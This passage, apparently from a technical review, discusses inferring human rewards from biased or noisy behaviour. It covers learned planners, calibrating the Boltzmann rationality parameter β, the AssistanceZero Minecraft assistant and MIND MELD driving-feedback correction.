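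Algorithm 1, which learns the planner, has the best overall average, but its lead over assuming optimality comes entirely from the noisy demonstrators. An observer who assumes optimality has to treat every random step as deliberate, which can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For the demonstrator whose only fault was noise, that observer obtained 8.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 91.4% for Algorithm 1.

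The better evidence that Algorithm 1 learned biases comes from comparing it with the network that assumes Boltzmann noise, on demonstrators that have both noise and a bias. On the two hyperbolic discounters, Algorithm 1 scored about 99% and the Boltzmann network about 76%. Algorithm 1 was five points ahead on the myopic demonstrator, level on the underconfident one, and five points behind on the overconfident one. Some of the large gain on the hyperbolic discounters may come from learning their noise more accurately. Heavy discounting can shrink the differences in value between options, which makes Boltzmann choices more random, and a network trained on such a demonstrator would learn that extra randomness too.

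The same two demonstrators account for the whole benefit of knowing some rewards. On them, the algorithm that merely started near optimal also scored about 76%. On the other ten it averaged 88.4%, slightly more than Algorithm 1's 87.7%. Shah had expected known rewards to help much more. Shah and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 1 is at a disadvantage because it starts with an untrained network, while most of the demonstrators were close to optimal. An observer could start near optimal and then train on known rewards, but Shah and colleagues report no test of this.

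The scoring also made biases look less harmful than they might be elsewhere. As Shah explained to Filan, the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. In these grids, a plan that goes to that square and stays there collects nearly all the available reward. A biased demonstrator that eventually reaches the square shows where it is, even to an observer who has misunderstood the route. But an observer who has to trade one reward against another, as in the choice between A and B, needs to know how much more one is worth, and the score does little to test that.

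### Is a rough planner worse than a wrong one?

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias brings some benefit, but that this benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from planning with a neural network instead of an exact method. They measured the loss on the optimal demonstrator, which has no bias to learn, so learning could not offset any of it. The exact planner scored 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%.

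The full results support the conclusion more strongly for the five biased demonstrators without noise. The exact planner, which ignored their biases, averaged 95.3%, while Algorithm 1, which learned from their behaviour, averaged 86.5%. On these grids, exact planning with the wrong model of the demonstrator worked better than approximate planning with a model fitted to the demonstrator.

With noisy demonstrators, the result reverses. The exact planner's average falls to 48.1%, compared with 92.5% for Algorithm 1. Its score on each noisy demonstrator is close to that of the network that assumes optimality, so the failure seems to come from the assumption about noise, not from the planning. None of the comparisons gave an exact planner the right amount of noise. An experimenter could do this by estimating β on known-goal tasks, which would need far less data than training a network. The results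 don't show how much of Algorithm 1's advantage would then remain.

The network was weak partly because it performed only ten rounds of the value calculation, while a trip between opposite corners of the grid takes 26 moves even without walls. Shah recalled that ten rounds were probably too few for the network to reproduce optimal planning exactly. An early version learned badly until Shah worked out by hand what the network would have to compute and found that it lacked a necessary layer.

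These results also support Milli and Dragan's warning that a model can predict behaviour well and still give bad inferences. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner predicted only 26% of actions, while Algorithm 1 predicted 62%. Joint estimation without the near-optimal start predicted 72%, the most of any method, yet its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Its planner and reward function matched the behaviour together, but the reward function was useless by itself. Low accuracy is weaker evidence against a method than it seems, because several actions are often equally good. Still, an experimenter who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have chosen one of the worst at inferring rewards.

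No human participant could supply this much calibration data. The program received the demonstrator's choice in every square, not just along one route. At least half of each grid was open, so the 7,000 grids supplied nearly 700,000 squares even at that minimum. An experimenter could pool data from many people, but the network would learn a mixture of their planners. The simulation also guaranteed that each demonstrator planned the same way on the known and unknown grids, which nobody can guarantee for a person.

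### Skipping the planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, used a simpler method on the same benchmark. They trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, instead of learning how rewards produce behaviour and then working backwards. The network takes the demonstrator's policy in a grid and outputs a reward for every square, with the known rewards serving as the right answers during training. They used 5,000 policies for training, 2,000 to choose the best version of the network, and another 1,000 to test it.

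The direct method came close to the maximum score for every kind of demonstrator, and matched or beat Algorithm 1 each time. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest it does better because Algorithm 1 first approximates the planner, then solves a second problem using that approximation, so errors in the first stage carry over into the second. If so, the poor results of 2019 came from the network planner, not from a lack of information in the known-reward tasks.

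The method also worked outside grids. In simulations where a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, the demonstrator only reached towards the target and never touched the object. Using the inferred rewards, the robot learned to bring the object 82% of the way to the target on average, compared with 90% using the true rewards. An observer who took the gesture for an attempt at the task would have copied a useless movement. But the method needed 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 positions labelled with their reward.

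Inferring rewards directly from behaviour has a disadvantage that does not show up in the benchmark. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function given some behaviour depends on how the person plans and on how common that reward function is. Algorithm 1 learns only how the person plans, while the direct method learns both together, so its inferences also depend on which rewards the experimenter chose for the calibration tasks. This helps in the benchmark, because the unknown grids also have seven rewarded squares chosen at random. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that the known and unknown tasks come from the same distribution. But what people really want may be very different from the goals an experimenter assigns. An observer with a separate planner can then change the assumption about which rewards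 are likely and keep the planner, whereas the direct method would need new training data.

### Helping someone build a house

By 2020, Shah doubted that learning biases in this way would matter much for advanced AI, and was more optimistic about assistance games. In these games, a person and an assistant work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant learns about the goal from what the person does, and can help before it is certain. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built such a game in Minecraft, a video game about building things out of blocks.

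The goal is a house that fits in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each position can hold one of nine kinds of block or be empty, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. The player sees the house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, but the assistant does not.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions to find out how people build. The goal was known in every session because they gave each person a blueprint and asked them to build it quickly and efficiently. In half the sessions the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

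They then compared several models of a human builder. A builder trained only to earn points, with some Boltzmann-like randomness, finished 99% of the house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. It also predicted people's next actions very poorly. Its cross-entropy, a score that falls as a model gives more probability to the actions people took, was 12.2. In natural logarithms, that means it typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about one in 200,000. Laidlaw and colleagues trained this builder on the reward alone, so fitting its randomness to the recordings might have improved its predictions.

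A network trained to imitate the recordings had a much better score of 1.9, or about one chance in seven. But its small errors accumulated, and it finished only 41% of the house in ten minutes. The most useful model combined the two approaches. It used the imitating network to suggest human-like actions and searched through possible sequences of moves to favour those that earned points. A single setting controlled the balance between the two, and at the chosen value the model predicted people's actions nearly as well as pure imitation and finished 75% of the house in the same time.

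This is close to the middle ground Shah and colleagues recommended in 2019, between learning everything from data and assuming a particular bias. The search already provides competent planning, so the recordings only have to show how people depart from it. That may be why 18 sessions were enough, when Algorithm 1 needed thousands of complete policies.

The assistant then trained with the fixed human model as its partner. In every practice game, the model built from a random blueprint while the assistant tried to help without seeing it. Afterwards the program compared the assistant's guesses with the actual house. Over many games the assistant learned to estimate, from everything that had happened so far, which kind of block belonged in each position and what the person would do next. Like the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, this one infers the goal directly from behaviour, but the human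 model can generate as much practice behaviour as training requires.

To choose an action, the assistant searches through possible futures and averages the points over the houses it considers possible. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance to the house having a plank in a certain position. Counting only the immediate points, placing a plank there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. At 40%, it would lose 0.2 points on average, and the assistant should wait for more evidence.

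The human model affects how much the assistant learns from each action. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. The player removed a single block, and the assistant took down the others at that height. This makes sense only if people seldom remove blocks that belong. If the assistant had trained with a partner that often broke blocks by mistake, it would have learned much less from one removal.

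In simulation, the human model placed or removed 245 blocks when building alone and 179 with the assistant's help. Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people each build one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, once each alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate the experienced player, and with an expert human. People needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

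Both artificial assistants drew on the same recorded sessions, so the new one's advantage came from how it used them. The contribution of the human model's accuracy is less clear. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different human models and tested each assistant with all eight, and those trained with purely reward-seeking partners did worst. But these tests used simulated partners. Real people tried only one assistant trained in the game, so there is no direct evidence of how much worse they would have done with one trained with a less realistic partner.

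Since 2019, a model of human error fitted to tasks with known goals has helped real people whose goals the assistant had to infer. At least 11 of the 16 participants had contributed nothing to the model. The researchers also no longer had to run a neural planner backwards, which had been the weak point of Algorithm 1. But they chose the houses in both the recordings and the test, and the two sets were of the same general kind. Every correct block was also worth one point, so the assistant had to infer what a participant was building but not how much the participant cared about one part of the house compared with another.

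## Fitting one rationality parameter for each kind of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues use tasks with known goals to measure only a person's rationality parameter β, rather than learn her whole planner. They measure β separately for each kind of feedback. Someone who steers a robot clumsily may still see at once which of two finished routes is better, so her β could be low for steering and high for comparing routes.

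Researchers have usually ignored this difference. Many leave β out of their formulas, which amounts to setting it to 1, and others use the same value for all kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues allowed each piece of feedback its own β but did not estimate the values.

### Three ways to give feedback

Ghosal and colleagues worked with grids in which most squares have one of four colours. The reward function gives each colour a number of points, and r is the total a route collects. In a comparison, the person sees two routes, A and B, and chooses between them with probabilities given by the usual Boltzmann formula, applied to r(A) and r(B).

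In an emergency stop, she sees the route a robot plans to take and chooses the step t at which it should end. If the full route has T steps, she chooses among T + 1 stopping points, including not starting and not intervening:

P(t) = exp(β·r(first t steps)) / Σ exp(β·r(first k steps)), summed over k from 0 to T

Suppose the planned route crosses squares worth 1, 1, −2 and 0.5 points. The running totals are 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0.5, so the best choice is to stop the robot after two steps. Someone with a β of 1 stops it there 54% of the time, and someone with a β of 3 does so 94% of the time.

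In a demonstration, the person steers. Moves sometimes go astray, so she cannot settle on a whole route in advance, and the observer treats each move as a separate choice:

P(route) = the product, over all moves, of exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in square s, as in value iteration, but calculated on the assumption that the person will keep choosing in the same noisy way. The sum runs over every action b she could have taken. As in the economists' model, a square is worth more if it offers several good options. For two equally good options, this bonus is 0.69 points in the printed formula, whatever β is, but 0.69/β in the standard model.

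Boltzmann formulas remain in use for all three kinds of feedback, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

### Estimating β when the reward is known

In the calibration phase, the experimenter tells the person what each colour is worth. That leaves β as the only unknown, and the observer picks the value that makes her choices most probable. If she chose option c, this is

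β̂ = the β that maximises β·r(c) − log Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum covers every option c′ she had. With several choices, the observer adds up these expressions and maximises the total. For comparisons and stops, the best β is the one at which the model would earn, on average, as many points as the person did.

Suppose she answers 20 comparisons in which one route is always a point better. The estimate of β is about 1.1 if she gets 15 right and 1.7 if she gets 17 right. If she gets all 20 right, there is no finite estimate, because every increase in β makes a perfect record more probable. The calibration tasks must therefore be hard enough for people to make some mistakes.

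The observer also has to separate β from the size of the rewards, because behaviour reveals only the product of β and the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues do this by giving every reward function a length of 1, which means that its four numbers, one for each colour, must have squares that add up to 1. With only two colours, if the product is (1.2, 1.6), which has a length of 2, then β must be 2 and the rewards must be (0.6, 0.8), since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

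This rule is a convention rather than a measurement, and an observer who uses it cannot distinguish a person who cares more from one who is more reliable. A calibrated β therefore applies to a person's own goals only if she cares as much about the experimenter's points as about those goals. Under this rule, the observer could also infer β from enough answers about an unknown reward, without any known-goal tasks. The calibration phase is useful because the observer may get only a few such answers.

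### Simulated noise and simulated bias

The simulations used grids of 10 squares by 10, with a goal in the bottom-right corner that ended the trip. The simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four random reward functions that the program knew. The program fitted β to these 20, then received five pieces of feedback about a new reward function. It weighed 1,000 candidates by Bayes' rule, averaged them and planned for the average. The score was the normalised regret:

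regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

Each R is an amount of true reward. R_inferred is the reward from the plan made for the inferred reward function, R_true is the reward from the best possible plan, and R_random is the reward from moving at random. A score of 0 is therefore perfect, and a score of 1 means the plan does no better than random moves.

When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than a default of 1, and about the same regret as the true β. The fitted values were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. These conditions favored fitting, because the simulated people followed the observer's formula exactly.

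Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Short-sighted people discounted later rewards too heavily. Others focused on the most intense moment of a trip and neglected the rest. Optimists overestimated the chance that a move would turn out well, and pessimists underestimated it. All of them also made Boltzmann-rational choices with a β of 1, judged by their own distorted values, so the only error in assuming the default β of 1 was that it ignored their bias.

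No value of β can describe a bias, but a lower one can make the observer less sure of a wrong conclusion. Suppose a short-sighted person treats a prize three steps away as worth half its true value. Given a choice between nothing and a prize worth 2 points, she acts as if the prize were worth 1 and, with a β of 1, takes it 73% of the time. An observer who knows the prize is worth 2 but ignores the bias will fit a β of 0.5. If she then chooses between the same prize and 1.2 points immediately, she takes the prize 45% of the time. A β of 1 predicts 69%, and the fitted value predicts 60%. Both wrongly predict that she will usually take the prize, but the fitted value is closer to her actual behavior.

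Fitting β reduced regret for the short-sighted people and for those who focused on intense moments, though an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Ghosal and colleagues report similar improvements in a simulated car on a three-lane road.

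The benefit also depended on the kind of feedback. When short-sighted people gave comparisons, fitting β helped substantially, but over a narrower range of short-sightedness, because even the exact model failed when the short-sightedness was stronger. When they gave emergency stops, fitting hardly helped. Some biases affect only one kind of feedback. For example, a person who misjudges how often moves go astray will plan badly but can still judge two finished trips correctly.

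Fitting β did not help at all with optimism. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the β that an observer with unlimited demonstrations would fit for each candidate reward function. This β barely changed across reward functions for short-sighted people, but varied much more for optimists. The definitions of the two biases may explain the difference. A short-sighted person applies the same discount factor whatever the goal, while an optimist distorts the probability of each outcome according to its value, so the distortion changes with the reward function. A β that fits an optimist on four goals may therefore be wrong for the fifth.

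Even if an experimenter finds the same β on several known goals, it may not help to identify an unknown one. For the most short-sighted people, β hardly varied and the Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour almost perfectly, yet an observer using the fitted β still did worse than one who knew the bias. Nearly every candidate reward function explained the behaviour equally well, so the observer could not tell which was right.

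*Human irrationality*, from which Ghosal and colleagues took their models of bias, reports that always assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a β of 10 reduced an observer's accuracy far more than the biases did when the observer knew about them. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off. The observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. A β of 10 allows for few mistakes, so a lower value might have reduced accuracy less.

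### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise experimenters who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side, and their argument against guessing high is sound. If a person makes a mistake that loses her d points, an observer who assumes the value β̂ will give that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂·d) under the true reward function. For a one-point mistake, the limit is 0.37 if β̂ is 1 and 0.007 if it is 5. An observer who guesses high may therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake.

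They also try to prove that setting β̂ too low does no harm when the person never errs. According to their Proposition 1, the true reward function is then a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂, meaning that no other reward function makes her choices more probable.

Correct choices can still favour the wrong reward function. Suppose the true rewards for two colours are (0.6, 0.8), and a person correctly chooses one square of the first colour over nothing. With the estimated rationality parameter, β̂, at 1, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of 65%. A reward function of (1, 0), which also has length 1, gives it a probability of 73%. After ten such choices, the wrong reward function is about 3.5 times as likely as the true one.

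The proof is mistaken because, although the person's choice has the most points of all her options under the true reward function, another reward function may give that choice even more. The proof also drops the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which depends on the reward function too. With β̂ at 10, the two probabilities are 99.8% and almost 100%, so the proposition is nearly true for observers who guess high. It fails for the observers it was meant to reassure, those who guess low, because an observer who expects mistakes and sees none will conclude that the gaps between options are wide.

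A wrong β can distort the ranking of options here, also because every reward function must have length 1. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact if the observer can scale the inferred rewards to compensate. With the length fixed, the observer cannot do that, and may have no candidate reward function that reproduces the behaviour.

Suppose the person's true β is 1 and her rewards are (0.6, 0.8). She answers an unlimited number of comparisons between each colour and nothing, and the observer finds the best-fitting reward function of length 1. The observer then adds an equal number of direct comparisons between the two colours and fits the reward function again.

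| β the observer assumes | Each colour against nothing | With direct comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.61, 0.79) | (0.47, 0.88) |
| 1 (correct) | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 5 | (0.17, 0.99) | (0.67, 0.74) |

With the first set of questions, overestimating β is much worse than underestimating it. The person turns down the first colour 35% of the time. An observer who assumes a β of 5 can explain this only if that colour is worth very little, and so assigns most of the reward to the other colour. With the second set, underestimating β is somewhat worse. The person prefers the second colour to the first only 55% of the time, but an observer who assumes a β of 0.2 infers a large difference in reward from this slight preference. Which error does more damage therefore depends on the questions, even when the observer has plenty of answers.

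In the simulations, which used few answers, plans made with the default β of 1 had about as little regret as plans made with the fitted value when the true β was above 1. But the default produced larger errors in the reward values, measured by the squared distance from the true ones. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that adding the same amount to every colour's reward can leave behaviour unchanged. That is not generally true when reaching the goal ends the trip, because a bonus on every square makes wandering more attractive.

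Averaging is another possible explanation. An observer who underestimates the rationality parameter remains unsure and averages over many reward vectors that point in different directions, which makes the average shorter. If the true rewards are (0.6, 0.8) and the average is (0.3, 0.4), the plan is the same but the squared error is 0.25. Shorter rewards do no harm if only the colours count, but they can lead to a wrong decision if the robot has to weigh them against something in fixed units, such as a penalty for delay.

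How useful fitting appears also depends on the default it is compared with. With short-sighted demonstrators, a default of 0.5 came closer to the fitted β than a default of 1 did, and a default of 5 did even worse. Part of the calibration phase's advantage over a default of 1 therefore came from that default being too high, and an experimenter could get some of the same benefit without calibration by choosing a lower one.

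Setting β too high may be especially harmful for demonstrations. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards on simulated grids from one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 records of when a supervisor would stop the robot. They then made one kind of feedback much noisier without changing the β that the program used for it. The true β fell to 0.1 for demonstrations, where the program still used 10, and to 0.01 for comparisons, where it still used 5.

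On two of the grids, the program kept 19% and 10% of its usual score when it learned only from the noisy demonstration, and 79% and 25% when it learned only from noisy comparisons. With all four kinds of feedback, it kept 90% on both grids when the comparisons were noisy, but only 38% and 50% when the demonstration was. So one misread demonstration outweighed hundreds of sound pieces of feedback. Each factor in the combined probability has its own β, so a β that is too high for one kind of feedback gives that kind too much weight relative to the others.

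However, these figures overstate the harm of a wrong β. At a β of 0.1 or 0.01, people choose almost at random, so their feedback would be nearly useless even to a program given the correct β. Baur and colleagues do not report results for such a program. They also tested only overestimates of β, so their results cannot show whether underestimating it is safe.

### Choosing the next question

An observer who can choose what to ask needs β to select a question as well as to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues' program picks the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is the average amount the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the reward function. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to A being 2 points better than B and 2 points worse. Asking the person to compare them gives nearly one bit of information if the person's β is 10, about half a bit if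 it is 1, and less than a hundredth of a bit if it is 0.1.

Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to ask for demonstrations early on and comparisons later, to refine the estimate. But their experiments treated every answer as free of error. Ghosal and colleagues later found that the best choice depends on β, even when β is the same for every kind of feedback. Demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons when it was low.

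They explain this with a small constructed example. The person cares about one of several features, and the program does not know which. A few bold options would reveal a lot about what she wants, while many cautious ones would reveal little. If she is reliable, she will demonstrate a bold option, but if she is erratic, she will probably end up with a cautious one because there are more of them. A comparison can offer her just two bold options, but the program may ask about a feature she does not care about, which would make her answer worthless. In this example, demonstrations overtake comparisons when β is about 1.

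Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a wrong β does more harm when the program chooses questions or when it interprets the answers. For each step, they gave the program either the true β or a default. In one test the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1. The value used for choosing questions mattered a great deal, because a program with the true values asks for comparisons, and interpreting comparisons with a β of 1 only underestimates the true value.

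In another test the default β was 10, and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The program mostly asked for demonstrations even with the default, so using the default to choose feedback did less harm than using it to interpret the demonstrations.

The first test weakens the advice to guess low. An observer who underestimates β for comparisons may still interpret them well enough, but will ask for them too rarely. To choose between kinds of feedback, the observer needs to know how reliable the person is at each one compared with the others, and a low guess applied to all of them doesn't provide that information.

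The same reasoning applies to choosing whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that a less reliable person is often more informative, because her mistakes help reveal how much better one option is than another. For instance, someone with a β of 1 picks the better of two options 52% of the time if it is worth 0.1 points more, and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 points more.

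Barnett and colleagues assume that the observer knows each person's β in advance, and known-goal tasks are one way to obtain it. Their method, like Ghosal and colleagues', ignores that some answers take more time and effort than others. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) takes this difference into account when choosing whom to ask for feedback and when.

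### Seven people under time pressure

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people, aged 21 to 58, using the same kind of grid as in the simulations. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen always showed how many points each colour was worth, and reaching the goal earned another 250 points.

The demonstrations were designed to be hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six moves a second, and if they didn't press a key in time, they kept sliding in the same direction. For comparisons, they could take as long as they liked to study two finished routes, with a count of the steps spent on each colour, so they could have worked out the colour points with a little arithmetic.

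The program fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the reward functions, then used that β to infer the fifth from the person's feedback on it. Repeating this for each reward function gave five trials per person, or 35 in all. For demonstrations, the fitted β led to better results than the default of 1 (p = 0.02). For comparisons, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), because people made few mistakes and there was little noise to correct.

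The clearest improvement came when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). A separate β for each kind of feedback should help most here, since the program can learn that a person steers badly and ask her to compare routes instead. But the study made steering difficult and comparing easy, so it shows that a program can detect a large difference in reliability, not that such differences are common. The five trials from each person also reused much of the same calibration data. If the statistical test treated all 35 trials as independent, it overstated the evidence.

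Only the points for the colours changed between calibration and test. The person, controls, speed and session stayed the same. The reward function was "unknown" only to the program, and the person could read it on the screen. Someone acting on her own wishes has no such list. She may be unsure how much one thing matters to her compared with another, and that uncertainty could lower her β in a way that tasks with stated points would not reveal.

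She may also be more motivated. Participants received $15 whatever their score, so they had no financial reason to try harder. People who care more about their own goals than about points that earn them no money would have a higher β when pursuing those goals, and the calibrated value would be too low.

Ghosal and colleagues describe their method as deliberately simple rather than practical, and note that an observer could also fit β while the reward is unknown. They acknowledge that getting a person to adopt a given reward function may be hard, but cite a driving-simulator study in which calibration worked well.

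## Correcting each person's driving feedback after practice runs with known answers

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) ran that driving-simulator study for *MIND MELD*. Ghosal and colleagues fitted one β for each kind of feedback, whereas MIND MELD learns how each person errs. An observer can use a low β to give someone's feedback less weight, but not to correct it. An observer who knows that someone always turns the steering wheel too far can work out how far they should have turned it.

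MIND MELD is an imitation learning method, in which a robot learns to act as a person shows or tells it to, without inferring a reward function that describes what the person wants. It still follows the same two stages, with steering corrections in place of rewards.

### Steering a car that does not respond

In the simplest form of imitation learning, a person drives and the car learns which way to steer in each situation. Once the car strays from the route, it encounters situations the person never showed it, and its mistakes lead to more mistakes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the car drive while a person indicates how it should be steering. It then adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the car and has it drive again.

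DAgger works well when the corrections are perfect, but people find them hard to give. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) point out in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* that the car does not respond to the wheel while the person is correcting it. Drivers normally ease off the wheel as the car turns, so without that response they can easily turn it too far or at the wrong moment.

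For the calibration phase of the 2022 study, the experimenters prepared 16 recorded drives towards a large orange ball. Some reached the ball and others went wrong. Participants believed that a learning program was driving, and turned a steering wheel to show it what to do. The first four drives were practice. For the other 12, a path planner found a route to the ball from the car's current position, and a controller calculated the wheel angle needed to follow it, which served as the right answer for that moment.

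### A short code for each person

A neural network then learned to turn people's corrections into the right answers:

corrected angle at time t = a(t) + f(z(t), w)

Here a(t) is the person's wheel angle at time t, and z(t) is the network's summary of her wheel angles shortly before and after t. The code w is a short list of numbers describing how she errs, and f is the part of the network that calculates the adjustment.

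The network has to look ahead in the recording because some people react late. When the car should start turning, a late person's wheel is still straight, and only her next movements show what she was about to do. The network can look ahead because the car retrains after the drive, when the whole recording is available. Another part of the network is used to recover w from the summary and the adjustment. Training favours values of w that this part can recover, which pushes w to hold information about the person's errors.

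One participant turned the wheel 34 degrees too far on average and about 0.9 seconds late, so the network made this person's corrections smaller and earlier. Another turned it 32 degrees too little and 1.7 seconds late, so the network made those corrections larger and earlier.

Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people, adjusting its parameters and everyone's codes together, and then froze the network. A new person starts with the average code and completes the same drives, while the program adjusts only her code. Unlike Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1, MIND MELD can pool data from many people without losing the differences between them, because the codes capture those differences. Twelve short drives are therefore enough to calibrate someone new.

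### Teaching the car a new route

Another 42 people completed the calibration drives and then taught cars a new route. The new route had more obstacles and needed more turns, according to a project page for *MIND MELD*. Each person gave one demonstration to start training three cars. One car then learned from further demonstrations, one from the person's corrections as given (ordinary DAgger), and one from corrections adjusted by the frozen network. Each car had 12 rounds of teaching, and the order of the methods was random.

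The cars taught with MIND MELD reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those taught with ordinary DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as those taught by plain imitation. After seven rounds, every MIND MELD car had reached the ball at least once, which neither of the other methods ever achieved. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger was generally larger for people who tended to give their corrections later (r = .36).

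The adjustments brought the 42 people's steering angles 37.6% closer to the right answers. However, Schrum and colleagues measured this on the same calibration drives they had used to estimate the codes. In the 2021 pilot, the improvement was 63% on a drive left out of training, but all 34 participants had helped train the network. Neither figure measures how accurately the system corrects a new person on a new drive. The evidence for that is indirect and comes from how much better the cars drove.

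To see what the codes contained, the experimenters lined up each person's steering with the right answers by stretching or compressing time. The remaining difference in angle measured how much the person over- or under-corrected, and the time adjustment measured how early or late they were. Across 118 people, the codes correlated with over-correcting (r = −.47) and with early or late feedback (r = .49). The signs mean little because the direction of a code is arbitrary. Each correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation between people, so the codes reflect these habits only loosely.

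### How much of the improvement is personal?

Some of the improvement could come from correcting mistakes that most people make. Schrum (2023), in *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested this by adjusting each person's feedback with another randomly chosen person's code and retraining the car.

| How the program treated the feedback | Average final distance from the ball |
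|---|---|
| Left it uncorrected (DAgger) | 24.8 |
| Corrected it with another person's code | 22.2 |
| Corrected it with the person's own code | 20.4 |

Using someone else's code gave 2.6 of the 4.4 points of improvement over DAgger, or about 60%, so an experimenter could get more than half of the benefit without calibrating the new person. The other 1.8 points, which came from using the person's own code, are still substantial. The comparison may understate this personal benefit if the feedback came from the original MIND MELD sessions, because people in those sessions gave feedback to cars that were already learning from their own codes.

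Schrum also trained the system on deliberately wrong answers. Its advantage over DAgger shrank as the answers moved further from the planner's, but it still did better when they were off by 15%. An experimenter can therefore use a reasonable but imperfect planner for the calibration drives, at least when its answers are wrong in the same way throughout.

### Mistakes that might be preferences

The right answers are based on the assumption that everyone wants the shortest safe route. In the pilot paper, Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that some driving tasks have more than one good solution, since one person may prefer a scenic route and another the fastest. In the 2022 study, the experimenters set the destination but, as Schrum notes, never told participants to take the shortest path. The goal was therefore only partly known, and the system may have counted some participants' preferences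 as errors.

Suppose a driver likes to leave more room around obstacles than the planner leaves. On every calibration drive, she turns the wheel sooner and further than the planner would. The network treats this as a habit of acting early and over-correcting, so on the new route it makes her turns later and smaller. An observer who then inferred a reward function from the adjusted steering would conclude that she doesn't mind passing close to obstacles, because calibration would have removed the evidence of her preference.

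The cars taught with MIND MELD took more direct routes than those taught with DAgger. Schrum suggests that these routes are closer to what people intended, but calls the idea speculative. MIND MELD was trained on a planner's short routes, so it would tend to produce shorter routes whatever people wanted. Participants found the MIND MELD cars more likeable and trustworthy, and rated teaching them as less work, though they gave the same kind of feedback as with DAgger. This suggests that they did not mind having their feedback adjusted, but the MIND MELD cars also reached the ball more often, which could explain the ratings by itself.

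A later overview, *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (Gombolay, 2024), distinguishes getting a robot to behave as a person wants from getting it to infer the outcomes that the person values. It describes MIND MELD as a way of correcting the data before a robot learns behaviour from it. The same group has separate methods for inferring rewards. One, FLAIR, learns from people who perform the same task in different ways, but assumes that each of them performs it optimally. It therefore treats differences between people as preferences, while MIND MELD treats them as errors. Schrum proposed combining the two and having the robot ask people what they intended, but left this to future work.

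The new route used the same wheel, simulator and kind of destination as the calibration drives. Schrum and colleagues assumed that people err in the same way throughout, though they expected habits to change over longer periods. The study therefore supports a limited claim about two-stage estimation, that an estimate of someone's steering errors can remain useful on a harder drive of the same kind. It offers no evidence about errors in judging what is worth having, because the experimenters chose every destination.

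### Coaching the person

Correcting feedback behind the scenes doesn't make a person better at giving it. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023), in *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, used the codes to coach people. They trained the network so that a person's code also predicted how far she over- or under-corrected and how early or late she was. They found the code for which the network changed people's steering least, and treated it as a perfect teacher's code. The further a person's code was from this one, the stronger the spoken instruction. For example, someone who turned the wheel much too far would be told to turn it a lot less.

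In the first of three experiments, 27 people repeated the calibration drives four times. One group received helpful instructions about how far to turn the wheel, and their codes moved closer to the perfect one. In a second group, which received misleading instructions, the worst teachers heard that they were doing well and the best heard that they were making large errors. This group's codes moved further from the perfect one. A third group received no instructions, and their codes hardly changed, which supports the assumption that people's habits stay constant, at least within a session and on this measure.

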